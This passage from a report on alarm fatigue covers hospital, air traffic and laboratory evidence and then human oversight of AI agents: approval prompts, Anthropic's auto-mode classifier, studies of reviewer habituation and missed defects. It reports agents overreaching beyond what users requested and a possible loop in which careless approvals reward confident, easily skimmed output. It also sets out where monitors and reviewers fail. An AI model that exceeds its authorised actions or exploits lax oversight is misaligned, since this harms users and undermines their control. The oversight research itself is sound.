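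Even as a rule about performance, the figure is weakly supported. Rein and colleagues left out studies without a suitable comparison, added three others and measured the size of each effect, not just its statistical significance. Using 34 comparisons from 12 studies, they estimated the crossover at 0.65, with a confidence interval from 0.39 to 0.72. Only two of the 12 studies found that an aid made performance worse. Both came from the same research group and used similar tasks, and one was the experiment by Dixon and colleagues. Without those two studies, Rein and colleagues would have had no crossover to estimate. They also looked for a cut-off in predictive value but found no reliable relationship between predictive value and the benefit of the aid.

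Research on behaviour has found a similar number. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) pooled data from 22 articles about people who used an alarm or similar aid while doing another task. As the predictive value rose, people checked fewer alarms and acted on more of them without checking. The two trend lines met at a predictive value of about 70%, below which people were more likely to check an alarm than to act on it straight away.

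Schuler notes that this is close to Wickens and Dixon's figure, but that may be a coincidence because the two numbers measure different things. The data on checking alarms also came from only three articles. If the crossover is real, it marks the point where people start checking alarms before acting on them, not the point where they stop responding. A clerk who opens the invoice before acting on an agent's alert is using the alert as intended.

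### Air traffic controllers

Experiments with students last about an hour and put nobody in danger, but air traffic control involves trained staff and real stakes. Its computers raise a conflict alert when they predict that two aircraft will come too close together. The cry-wolf effect may have contributed to some mid-air collisions, according to *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009).

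For *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), largely the same team examined radar tracks around 497 conflict alerts at five facilities. They recorded whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft then changed course, how long the change took and whether the aircraft ended up closer than the rules allow. Overall, 47% of the alerts were false, but the team found no sign of a cry-wolf effect. Facilities with higher shares of false alerts did not have more unanswered true alerts, slower responses or more aircraft that came too close.

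One reason may be that controllers can judge an alert against what they already know, whereas students in the simulated chemical plant had only a red light to rely on. Controllers watch the same aircraft as the computer, so the alert is a backup. The radar tracks show that they often acted before it sounded, which means they had spotted the problem themselves.

Some of the false alerts may also have been useful. Rein and colleagues point out that two aircraft just outside the limit of five nautical miles do not count as a conflict, although many controllers would keep an eye on them. An alert about such a pair is false under the rule but helps the controller decide where to look. The alert about Halden Paper was similarly useful because it revealed an outdated database entry. A clerk learns nothing useful from an alert caused by a rounding difference, so clerks may be less patient with such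 alerts than the controllers were with theirs.

The study compared only five facilities, so a modest difference between them could have gone undetected. The alerts were also right about half the time, far more often than most agent checks would be when errors are rare.

Other air traffic alerts are much less accurate. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings at en route facilities, which handle aircraft between airports, were nuisance alerts. They based these estimates partly on how often and when controllers responded, so the figures are not independent evidence of whether false alerts make controllers respond less. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024), experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts in West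 African airspace over 11 months to be false. The remaining two are too few to measure how controllers respond to real alerts.

### Is there a defensible cut-off?

There is no single predictive value (the share of alarms that are true) at which people stop responding. In Getty and colleagues' experiment, responses slowed somewhere between 0.39 and 0.25. Some of the students in Manzey and colleagues' study ignored nearly every alarm at 0.5, but air traffic controllers showed no cry-wolf effect at about the same value. The results differ because the people differed in how much they had to gain from responding, what other work competed for their attention and how they could check whether an alarm was true.

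Schuler sets out a rule, credited to a colleague, that shows how the sensible cut-off depends on costs. It applies to someone who can check an alert and will learn the truth by doing so. If c is the cost of checking and b is the difference in value between catching a real error and missing it, then checking is better than ignoring when:

predictive value > c / b

Suppose the invoice clerk's three minutes cost the company €1.50, and catching an error saves it €300 on average. Checking is then worthwhile if more than 0.5% of alerts are real. Even the checks with a predictive value of 4.5% are well above that threshold. But if an alert concerns a wrong ledger account that would cost only €15 to fix later, the threshold rises to 10%, and the company would do better to ignore all such alerts than to check them all. A controller can check an alert by glancing at a radar screen, and a possible collision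 justifies doing so even when only two alerts in 315 are real.

There is also an upper cut-off. When the share of alerts that are real is above 1 − c / k, checking is a waste and the person should act on the alert immediately. Here k is the difference in value between correctly dismissing a false alert and wrongly acting on it. If holding back a correct invoice costs the company €30, the clerk should keep checking until 95% of alerts are real.

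These cut-offs would be best for the company, but the clerk may have different incentives. Participants in Getty and colleagues' experiment adjusted their responses to what it paid them for. A clerk whose manager counts the invoices cleared each hour loses time with every check but does not pay the €300 when an error gets through. It can then be rational for the clerk to ignore alerts even when their predictive value is high enough that ignoring them costs the company money.

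## Do false alarms slow the response to real emergencies in hospitals?

Nurses work for years with monitors whose alarms are mostly false or unimportant, so hospital studies can show effects that would not appear in an hour-long laboratory experiment. Two studies at the same children's hospital reached different conclusions about whether recent false alarms slow nurses down. Both included too few real emergencies to show directly whether false alarms slow the response to them. There is better evidence that nurses respond quickly when they have reason to think an alarm matters.

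### What sets off the alarms

For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm in five intensive care units in San Francisco in March 2013. The 461 patients set off 2,558,760 alarms. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 a day for each occupied bed, about one every eight minutes.

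The team's nurse scientists judged 88.8% of 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms to be false. About a third of the alarms for ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that stops the heart from pumping, were false, compared with 97% of those for an abnormally slow rhythm that starts in the heart's lower chambers.

One patient produced 45% of the judged alarms, so the 88.8% figure does not describe a typical patient. The patient's heartbeat gave a weak signal in most of the monitor's leads (its electrical views of the heart), and the algorithm missed beats that another lead showed clearly. The algorithm also missed visible beats in other patients. In 91% of the false alarms for a stopped heart, at least one lead showed a heartbeat.

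Monitor settings caused many other alarms. One patient's heart rate averaged 130 to 135 beats a minute, just above the hospital's default limit of 130. Nobody raised the limit or silenced the alarm for the patient's known irregular rhythm, and the monitor averaged 211 alarms an hour for six days. Poor signal quality, which loose or dried-out electrodes can cause, mattered less than the researchers expected. They rated the signal as poor in only 9% of false alarms.

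Even when an alarm was correct, the patient often needed no treatment. There were 168 correct alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, excluding those from one patient whose implanted device stopped each episode. Only 12 of these episodes lasted 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment, and all 12 were life-threatening.

### Deaths linked to alarms

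The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, published the alert *Medical device alarm safety in hospitals* in 2013. The alert cites 98 alarm-related events reported between January 2009 and June 2012, of which 80 ended in death and 13 in permanent loss of function.

The 80 deaths come from alarm-related events in general, not only those involving alarm fatigue. In 36 of the 98 events, someone had inappropriately turned an alarm off. In 30, the alarm system was absent or inadequate, and in 25, staff could not hear the alarm in every area. Some events had several causes. The Joint Commission calls alarm fatigue the most common contributing factor but gives no number for it. It also warns that hospitals report these events voluntarily, so the figures cannot show how common such events are or whether they are increasing. The Joint Commission also cites 566 alarm-related deaths in a US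 Food and Drug Administration database from 2005 to mid-2010, again without a figure for alarm fatigue.

Individual cases suggest that alarm fatigue can contribute to patient deaths. Drew and colleagues describe a hospital patient whose heart stopped after several low-heart-rate alarms. Nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing them, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. Alarm safety remains a requirement for accredited hospitals under the Joint Commission's *National Performance Goals* (2025), which took effect in January 2026.

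### Two video studies of nurses

For *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (2015), Bonafide and colleagues filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 children over 210 hours. Half the sessions took place in intensive care and half on a general ward. When a potentially critical alarm sounded and no clinician was in the room, they measured how long the nurse took to come in or look through a window or door.

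They then counted the same child's non-actionable alarms, whether false or unnecessary, over the previous two hours. The table gives the median response time and a statistical model's estimate, both in minutes.

| Non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care, median | Intensive care, modelled | Ward, median | Ward, modelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 9.8 | 7.7 |
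| 30–79 | 6.3 | 5.3 | 11.6 | 11.5 |
| 80 or more | 16.0 | 8.5 | 8.3 | 15.6 |

In intensive care, the modelled response time tripled from 2.8 to 8.5 minutes, though the 8.5-minute figure is based on only 27 alarms and has a 95% confidence interval of 4.3 to 12.7 minutes. On the ward, the modelled time doubled although the median fell slightly, because the slowdown was among the slowest responses. Nurses there answered three-quarters of new alarms within 18 minutes when there had been few recent alarms, and within 58 minutes when there had been 80 or more.

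These figures do not prove that the earlier alarms caused the delays. The sample was too small to adjust for differences between nurses or patients, such as workload and severity of illness. A nurse with more patients might respond more slowly regardless of how many false alarms there had been.

Bonafide's team published a larger study in *JAMA Pediatrics* in 2017. The team filmed 38 nurses and 100 children in one inpatient unit for 551 hours, according to a summary by the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, where both studies took place. This time the researchers could adjust for other influences on response time. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that the number of non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours made no difference to how quickly nurses responded.

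For general wards, the later result is more convincing because it comes from more data and a better analysis. It does not overturn the intensive care result, since the later study took place on a medical unit. Comparing busy and quiet two-hour periods also cannot reveal a slowdown that years of false alarms have already caused in all the nurses. Only 50 of the 11,745 alarms in the 2017 study were actionable, about one in 235, and the adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes. Nurses may have been slow even in quiet periods because they had already learned that most alarms required no action.

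### How nurses decide which alarms to answer

Other circumstances made a large difference in the 2017 study. Healio gives these adjusted median response times:

| Quicker response | Minutes | Slower response | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm for a lethal heart rhythm | 1.2 | Alarm for another condition | 10.4 |
| Nurse has one patient | 3.5 | Nurse has more than two patients | 10.6 |
| Nurse has under a year's experience | 4.4 | Nurse has a year or more | 8.8 |
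| Child is on the complex care service | 5.3 | Child is not | 11.1 |
| Earlier alarms needed intervention | 5.5 | Earlier alarms did not | 10.7 |
| No family in the room | 6.3 | Family in the room | 11.7 |

Nurses also slowed down towards the end of the working day, according to HealthDay, a health news service.

Bonafide and colleagues suggest that nurses use rules of thumb to judge how likely an alarm is to signal a life-threatening condition. This would explain why they respond faster to a child whose earlier alarms needed action. It could also explain why they respond more slowly when a parent is present, since a parent can call for help. Experienced nurses respond more slowly than new ones, perhaps because they have become less responsive over the years or perhaps because they are better at recognising harmless alarms.

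The nurses' judgement appears to have been good. HealthDay reports that they usually reacted quickly to urgent alarms, and Bonafide told it that they were "doing a great job predicting which alarms were going to be important". The slow responses did not endanger any of the 100 children. But 50 actionable alarms are too few to rule out rare disasters. Even if none of the 50 had a harmful delay, the true rate of harmful delays could be as high as 6%.

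Data from the 2015 study show why a nurse might treat alarms so differently. In intensive care, 39% of oxygen alarms were actionable, compared with 1% of heart-rate alarms. Although 95% of the heart-rate alarms correctly reported the child's condition, that condition hardly ever needed a response. On the ward, only 2% of oxygen alarms were actionable. A nurse who knows the type of alarm and the patient can therefore judge whether a response is needed far better than the overall share of actionable alarms would allow.

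Nurses in a Dutch intensive care unit for newborns seem to have made similar judgements. For *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms* (2017), Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues filmed the rooms of ten infants for about 2,400 hours. When no nurse was in the room, one came within 90 seconds for only 26% of critical alarms. Yet most nurses in the unit considered critical alarms clinically relevant. They said they checked the alarm on a handheld device and considered the infant's history before deciding whether to go.

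Nurses were more likely to respond to alarms for a slow heartbeat than for low oxygen, and to alarms that lasted longer. They responded faster to unstable infants and more slowly to those with chronic illnesses. A low response rate is not always a sign of neglect, since half of the low-oxygen alarms lasted ten seconds or less and many ended before a nurse could have reached the room.

### Busy emergency departments

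*Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 396,011 alarms from three Swedish emergency departments over two months. About 86% were technical, such as loose-sensor warnings. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm a high-severity alarm on the monitor and 132 seconds for a low-severity one.

Response times for high-severity alarms barely changed as the number of alarms rose. The median rose by one second for every 128 additional alarms an hour, compared with one second for every 4.8 additional alarms an hour for low-severity alarms. At those rates, 100 more alarms an hour would add less than a second to the median response time for high-severity alarms and about 21 seconds for low-severity ones.

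The monitors' design probably explains part of the difference. Someone must confirm high-severity alarms at the bedside, while low-severity alarms stop if the patient's readings return to normal. Johansson and colleagues could not separate true alarms from false ones, so their results measure the effect of alarm volume, not of false alarms. Confirming an alarm also does not prove that someone assessed the patient.

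The researchers interviewed 20 staff members. Some thought the noise delayed responses to patients' alarms, while others believed colleagues still reacted quickly to the severe ones. Nobody had the job of watching the central screens. One physician said an alarm could go unanswered when the nurse was away because everyone else assumed it was someone else's problem.

### Reducing the number of alarms

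Hospitals have cut alarms by changing default settings, delaying alarms by a few seconds, and adjusting the limits for each patient. But removing thousands of alarms can still make little difference. After a study by Drew and colleagues, their hospital changed one type of heart-rhythm alarm to a silent message because the rhythm needs no treatment. Drew and colleagues expected this to remove more than 4,000 audible alarms a month, only about 1% of the total.

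Changing several rules together can reduce alarms much more. In *Mitigating Alarm Fatigue and Improving the Bedside Experience by Reducing Nonactionable Alarms*, Yang, Su and colleagues (2024) tested conditional rules, which sound an alarm only in specified circumstances, in two units of a children's hospital. Philips (2026), which makes patient monitors, reports that the median number of alarms per patient per day fell by 75% in intensive care and 82% in the heart unit. The reduction was still 74% after two years.

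To check whether the quieter monitors had put patients at risk, Yang's team compared emergencies and moves to more intensive care in the year before the change and the year after (*Mitigating Alarm Fatigue and Improving the Care Provider, Patient and Family Experience*, conference poster, 2022). Philips reports no increase in such moves, but there was no comparison group, so other changes at the hospital could have hidden a small effect. Berg, Johnson and colleagues, in *Pediatrics*, also found fewer oxygen alarms after their children's hospital widened the default limits, with no change in the measures they used to check for harm.

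Estimates made from old alarm records tend to be optimistic. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* calculates that lowering the oxygen limit from 90% to 88% might remove 30% of low-oxygen alarms, adding a ten-second delay might remove 42%, and doing both might remove 55%. The combined figure is less than the sum because either change would remove some of the same alarms. The study describes these figures as hypothetical maximums because some patients' oxygen would have kept falling and set off the alarm anyway.

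Delaying alarms also postpones the ones that matter. Drew and colleagues calculated that a ten-second wait would have removed 85% of the correct ventricular tachycardia alarms. A 30-second wait, which they considered too extreme, would have left only the 12 life-threatening episodes, but staff would have learned of each one half a minute late.

### Whether fewer alarms bring faster responses

There is much less evidence that these changes improve how staff respond. A 2016 pilot in a transplant and heart intensive care unit switched off ten kinds of signal, added a delay to oxygen alarms and turned down the volume of less urgent alarms. These changes and standard staff training were not enough to improve alarm fatigue (*Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient*).

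Ron, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment*, studied two intensive care units in Israel that let nurses as well as doctors set the alarm limits. Observers counted any visible reaction as a response, even looking up at the monitor. The response rate rose only from 65% to 69% in the children's unit and stayed at 50% in the adult unit. Most nurses said they felt more confident about setting limits, so a team that only surveyed its staff could have wrongly concluded that responses had improved.

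Training and reminders have had somewhat better results. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* reports that effective responses rose from 39% to 47% after intensive care nurses received a manual. In an effective response, the nurse checked the alarm, interpreted the patient's signs and then dealt with the cause or told a doctor. This measure is more useful than speed because a nurse can silence an alarm quickly without looking at the patient.

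*Improving nurses' alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder* (2026) compared nurses who used a reminder tool with a control group. Nurses with the tool adjusted alarm limits more often. They also responded faster than before and repeated alarms became less frequent, but those two findings come from comparing the same group before and after it used the tool, so they are weaker evidence that the tool was responsible.

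The most recent review, *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units* (Ong, Vidanes and colleagues, 2026), examined 13 publications, only eight of which reported original research or projects. It found some evidence of fewer unnecessary alarms and shorter response times, mostly from earlier reviews of varied studies. Direct evidence of better patient safety was limited.

### What applies to agent alerts

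Agent alarms, like hospital alarms, probably come disproportionately from a few sources. One patient caused nearly half of the rhythm alarms that Drew and colleagues judged, and one supplier with an unusual invoice layout could cause a similar share of the alarms in a clerk's queue. In *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit*, staff in a newborn unit began by looking for the largest source. They counted audible alarms for ten hours and traced 75% to the vital-signs monitors. The most common kind in the records was a lower-priority oxygen alarm that stopped without anyone silencing it. A team running agents can likewise count alarms by check, supplier and type of step before it changes any settings.

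People who receive agent alerts probably also estimate which ones matter. If bank-detail alerts are usually right and rounding alerts almost never are, a clerk can learn to open the bank-detail alerts promptly even when most alerts are false. This works only if the clerk can tell the two apart. In the 2015 study, most alarms sent a text message to the nurse's phone that gave the room number and the word "monitor" but nothing about the patient's condition.

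Nurses know the patient, can look through the door and may hear from a parent or colleague that something is wrong, whereas a clerk may know nothing about an invoice except what the alert displays. Nurses' good judgement is therefore weak evidence that clerks would pick out the important alerts equally well.

Many hospital alarms stop because the patient recovers, so waiting is a reasonable response. Waiting could also help an agent when a database is briefly unavailable, but it won't correct an error such as reading €1,840 as €1,340.

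However, an agent workflow can hold a payment until someone has looked at the alert, while a patient's illness continues during the wait. A ten-minute response would be worrying in intensive care but would rarely matter for an invoice. The greater risk is that the clerk releases the payment without checking it, and most of the hospital studies measured how quickly staff responded rather than how carefully they did so.

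## Do people who oversee AI agents stop reading what they approve?

Many people who oversee agents seem to read approval prompts carelessly from the start. In the largest recent experiment, most participants approved a clearly dangerous command even early in a session, and those who had already answered dozens of prompts did worse. Smaller studies found better oversight under other conditions, and in one, people improved with practice.

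All of this evidence concerns approval prompts or the review of finished work. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have directly measured how people respond to a stream of true and false error alerts from an agent.

### One dangerous command per session

In August 2026, Anthropic announced that "auto mode" would become the default in its coding agent, Claude Code, on most individual and team plans. In this mode, a model called a classifier reviews the agent's actions in place of the user and sorts them into acceptable and unacceptable ones. To compare the classifier with human review, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. None of the dangerous commands ran. The testers knew they were being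 evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured.

The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two objected, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
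| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers blocked 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed, so the commands that got past the classifier were apparently harder for people to spot too. Blocking every command that either the tester or the classifier flagged would have stopped 943 of them, or 89.6%, so human review would have added little to the classifier in this test.

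The testers also did worse as sessions went on, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

### How much of the failure is fatigue?

If testers had blocked 17% of the commands throughout, they would have blocked 179 instead of 143. By that estimate, a decline during the session accounts for about 36 of the 910 wrong approvals, and the other 874 have some other cause.

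One likely cause is that the testers were working in a test environment and not on their own code, so approving a bad command had no consequences for them, while reading every prompt took time. Students in the simulated chemical plant ignored alarms for similar reasons. But people normally take more care when they know someone is evaluating them, so the setting could have affected the result in either direction.

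Some testers may not have understood the command. Anthropic calls them professional testers but does not report whether they could recognise the commands as dangerous when asked directly. Others may already have had a habit of clicking "approve" from months of using agents. In that case, repetition before the session would have made them less careful, just as years of false alarms may slow nurses down even in quiet periods.

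The drop from 17% to 5% is also less certain than the overall result. Anthropic does not say that the vendor randomized the session length or the position of the dangerous prompt. If testers worked at their own pace, those who completed 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Anthropic also gives no group sizes. If, for example, 100 testers saw the command after 50 or more prompts, a true rate from about 2% to 11% would be compatible with the 5% result.

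Another missing figure is how often testers refused harmless commands. Someone who refuses 5% of all commands at random will also refuse 5% of the dangerous ones. Ordinary Claude Code users refuse 3% of permission prompts, so testers late in a session may have been little better than chance at spotting dangerous commands, although the two groups are not strictly comparable.

It is still plausible that repetition makes reviewers less careful, and many people who design agent systems assume it does. Turan compares a guard that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends 500, and expects the second reviewer to approve a malicious action by reflex. But Turan's results come from a model of reviewer fatigue, so they do not show when real people tire.

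### What approval rates reveal

Claude Code's 97% approval rate could come from either careful or careless users. If 3% of commands were bad, a user who caught every bad one would approve 97%. A user who refused 3% of commands at random would also approve 97%, but would let through nearly all of the bad ones. The planted command in the tester study is more informative than the approval rate because we can only tell these users apart if we know which commands were bad.

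Anthropic thinks such a high approval rate suggests that many users are approving by reflex. It points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, which does suggest that people read plans. However, a safe plan may still not be what the user wanted, while users have little reason to reject a command that lists the files in a folder. The gap between the 3% and 39% rejection rates therefore reflects both how carefully people read and how often there is something to reject.

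Users may also read an agent's plan instead of its commands. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites interviews and observations of experienced developers who treated the plan as a faithful guide to what the agent would do. This saves a lot of reading but fails when the agent departs from the plan.

Many users have turned off some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. About 5% allowed every shell command. Another 43% allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which Anthropic considers nearly the same in practice. The share of users with such a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission prompts off.

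A developer who writes a rule to skip approval prompts has made a deliberate decision, which is different from the lapse of approving a command unread. The decision may be sound on a disposable test machine, but another developer may do the same on a company server because the prompts are irritating. The usage figures do not distinguish between these cases, and in both, a rare dangerous command would run without anyone seeing it.

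Fewer approvals can also mean that people are overseeing the agent differently. An earlier Anthropic study of Claude Code found that experienced users let the agent run longer without approving each step but interrupted it more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*. The Decoder gives a more skeptical account of the same study, reporting that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and that experienced users give the agent more freedom without intervening much more often.

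Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how much harm each session did and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison avoids the artificial setting of the tester study, but users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

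### A simulation where people blocked more

People did much better in a simulation reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a scripted assistant through 18 actions in an imaginary day of emails and travel. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

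The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of this overreach and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required, so they were clearly distinguishing between the two. The tester study has no figure for harmless commands, so it cannot show whether its testers did the same.

Several differences could explain why they blocked so much more than Anthropic's testers. The prompts described each action in plain language, and the study took about 11 minutes on average. Overreach made up 39% of the prompts, while Anthropic's testers saw one planted command in a session that could include dozens of harmless ones. The alarm experiments with students suggest that people respond more when a larger share of signals are real.

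Participants may have read more carefully than the 59.6% suggests, because some probably welcomed the extra help. Thirty of the 34 approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven approved a public post announcing that the user was travelling.

Reducing the number of prompts did not improve the results. A second group of 44 people reviewed only ten actions, including all seven cases of overreach, while a model handled the routine ones. This raised the share of prompts that concerned overreach from 39% to 70%, but the group blocked 53.9% of the overreach, slightly less than the people who reviewed every action.

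A third group of 35 people wrote rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 81% of the rules. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts, but approved 67% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40% for the people who were asked to approve every action. The comparison is imperfect because each person's rules determined which prompts they saw.

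People develop little fatigue in an 11-minute session, so shorter queues might still help those who work with agents all day. But teams shouldn't assume that fewer prompts will make people read each one more carefully.

### What happens when a check visibly fails

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a test of error alerts. The researchers had 36 people complete six short Python programming tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. Each round included one task where the agent wrote correct code, one where its code contained a defect that the automatic checks missed, and one where the checks failed and a comment pointed out the problem. Participants had to get the checks to pass before they could hand over their work.

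Participants readily noticed the visible failures but fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects. They fixed 27.8% of the silent defects in the first round and 51.4% in the second, after seeing how their first three solutions had done. One participant said that learning of a failure made them suspect a trap and check more thoroughly. People who approve an agent's work in a real job seldom learn so quickly what they missed, so they may not improve in the same way.

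In 65 of the 71 cases where participants missed a defect, they had gone beyond the required checks, but much of this extra work could not have revealed the problem. In one task, the agent's code for adding up a customer's charges ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily expose this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. In 23 cases, participants did only generic checks, and in five they produced evidence of the defect without recognising it.

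Participants rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they left the defect in place. An invoice clerk could make the same mistake by opening every alert about a supplier's bank details but checking only that the invoice adds up before releasing the payment.

A visible failure may have made people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the task came right after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people had a correct task in between, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

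Every failed check in this experiment was a true alert, and people had to deal with it before they could continue. The results suggest that people act on alerts that are always right and that stop the work, but the experiment didn't test how the same people would respond after many false alerts.

Other experiments also give mixed results. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who reviewed the steps of an agent that operates a computer missed small but important errors. A redesigned display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), each participant used websites with manipulative designs, completing eight tasks alone and eight while overseeing an agent. People avoided more of the manipulation when overseeing the agent, so supervising does not always make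 people less careful.

### Code reviewers over several months

Experiments that last an hour or less cannot show what happens to reviewers over months. Two studies of GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code, cover a longer period. Both analysed 11,429 reviews of agent-written code by 400 people who reviewed such code repeatedly.

Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) found in *Beyond Lexical Metrics* that reviewers approved 30.5% of the code in the first half of their reviews and 36.6% in the second half. About half of the reviewers became more likely to approve, 28% became less likely and the rest did not change. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) reports that reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines of code as they gained experience.

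The comments that reviewers did write did not get significantly worse on any of the four measures Yu and colleagues used. These were how varied the vocabulary was, how much information the words carried, how often comments referred to specific code and whether comments asked for a concrete change. The average comment was about 18 words long at both the beginning and the end.

*Habituation at the Gate* interprets the rise in approvals as a sign that reviewers were approving agents' changes by reflex. In its favour, approval rates for human-written code fell in the same projects over the same period, so reviewers had not become more lenient about everything. The agents' proposed changes had not become smaller either. But the agents' code may have improved as reviewers learned which tasks to give them, and better code deserves more approvals and fewer comments. Evidence that the code approved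 later contained more defects would make the case for habituation much stronger.

*The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed developers twice. One developer said they now checked facts much less carefully than six months earlier, while another said they were spending more time asking whether the code was correct and secure. Overall, people who answered both surveys shifted their work towards verification.

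Most of the controlled research uses artificial tasks, as *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out. The GitHub studies avoid this problem but cannot isolate the cause of the changes they found. A convincing study of fatigue would follow people doing their own work and plant errors at random points.

### The dispute over human review

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the design of current agents makes people worse at overseeing them. Users have to pursue their own goal while judging the agent's actions, and the agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can read them, so approval becomes routine. People who delegate their work also get less practice at it and gradually lose the skill they need to recognise mistakes.

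They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success when they train an agent, careless approvals will reward output that is easy to skim and sounds confident. This would make the next version's output harder to review properly.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing an agent differs from using a search engine, because a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks for permission to act in the middle of carrying out a plan. They make this point in reply to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They want to keep human review but support it with breaks, task rotation, grouping of related decisions, and reviewers who do not benefit from approving the work.

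Their position paper takes its evidence for lost skills largely from other uses of AI, such as essay writing. Dissanayake and colleagues found no link between experience with agents and success at fixing silent defects, though their sample of 36 people was too small to rule one out. Programming skill did seem to matter, as advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners fixed 17%. This supports the claim that losing the underlying skill would weaken oversight.

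The technology news site The Next Web quotes Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, as saying that people repeatedly asked to approve actions will do a good job, then an okay one, "and pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job." He compares them to a nurse who answers every alert on the first day but misses a real emergency after weeks of false alarms.

The hospital evidence only partly supports this comparison. Nurses with more than a year's experience responded more slowly, but nurses still reached alarms for lethal heart rhythms within about a minute. Anthropic's testers also differ from Brandwine's description, since most of them did a poor job from the start.

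Brandwine's alternative is "accountability end to end". Each agent at Amazon has its own identity, logs record on whose behalf it acted, and the person who deployed it is responsible for any damage. Fixed limits also prohibit destructive actions. Accountability gives people a reason to deploy agents carefully, but it doesn't detect an error before the damage occurs. Amazon relies on the limits for that, and Brandwine's team does not consider them foolproof.

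The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, drawing on the Financial Times, reported that after a series of outages, junior and mid-level engineers at Amazon needed a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. But Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it had no such requirement and that AI-written code had caused none of the incidents.

Anthropic's classifier reduces risk but does not eliminate it, and the company still recommends that users themselves review Claude's high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that a business depends on. Simon Willison, an independent software developer who commented on Anthropic's announcement, agreed that constant approval requests do not lead to safe behaviour, but noted that the classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

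This advice is compatible with the finding that testers approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands. An engineer who reviews a few changes a week to a familiar system has more reason to read them, and more knowledge to judge them, than a tester working through dozens of prompts in someone else's code. The tester study did not measure the engineer's kind of review. Yan's participants blocked most of the overreach when the actions were few and easy to understand, which modestly supports the advice.

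The invoice company can estimate when a prompt before each payment would be worthwhile. If the clerk spends eight seconds on each of 200 prompts, about as long as Yan's participants did, the prompts take 27 minutes and cost about €13 a day. If stopping a bad payment saves €300 and the clerk stops only 5% of the bad payments that the automatic checks miss, the prompts cover their cost only when about one such payment a day reaches the clerk. If the clerk stops 60% of them, the prompts cover their cost when one reaches the clerk every two weeks.

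Suppose instead that the company asks the clerk only about payments to changed bank details. There are two a day, and the clerk spends three minutes on each, which costs €3 a day. If the clerk stops 60% of the bad payments, the reviews are worthwhile even if only one bad payment arrives every 60 days.

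## Where should the threshold for an alert be set?

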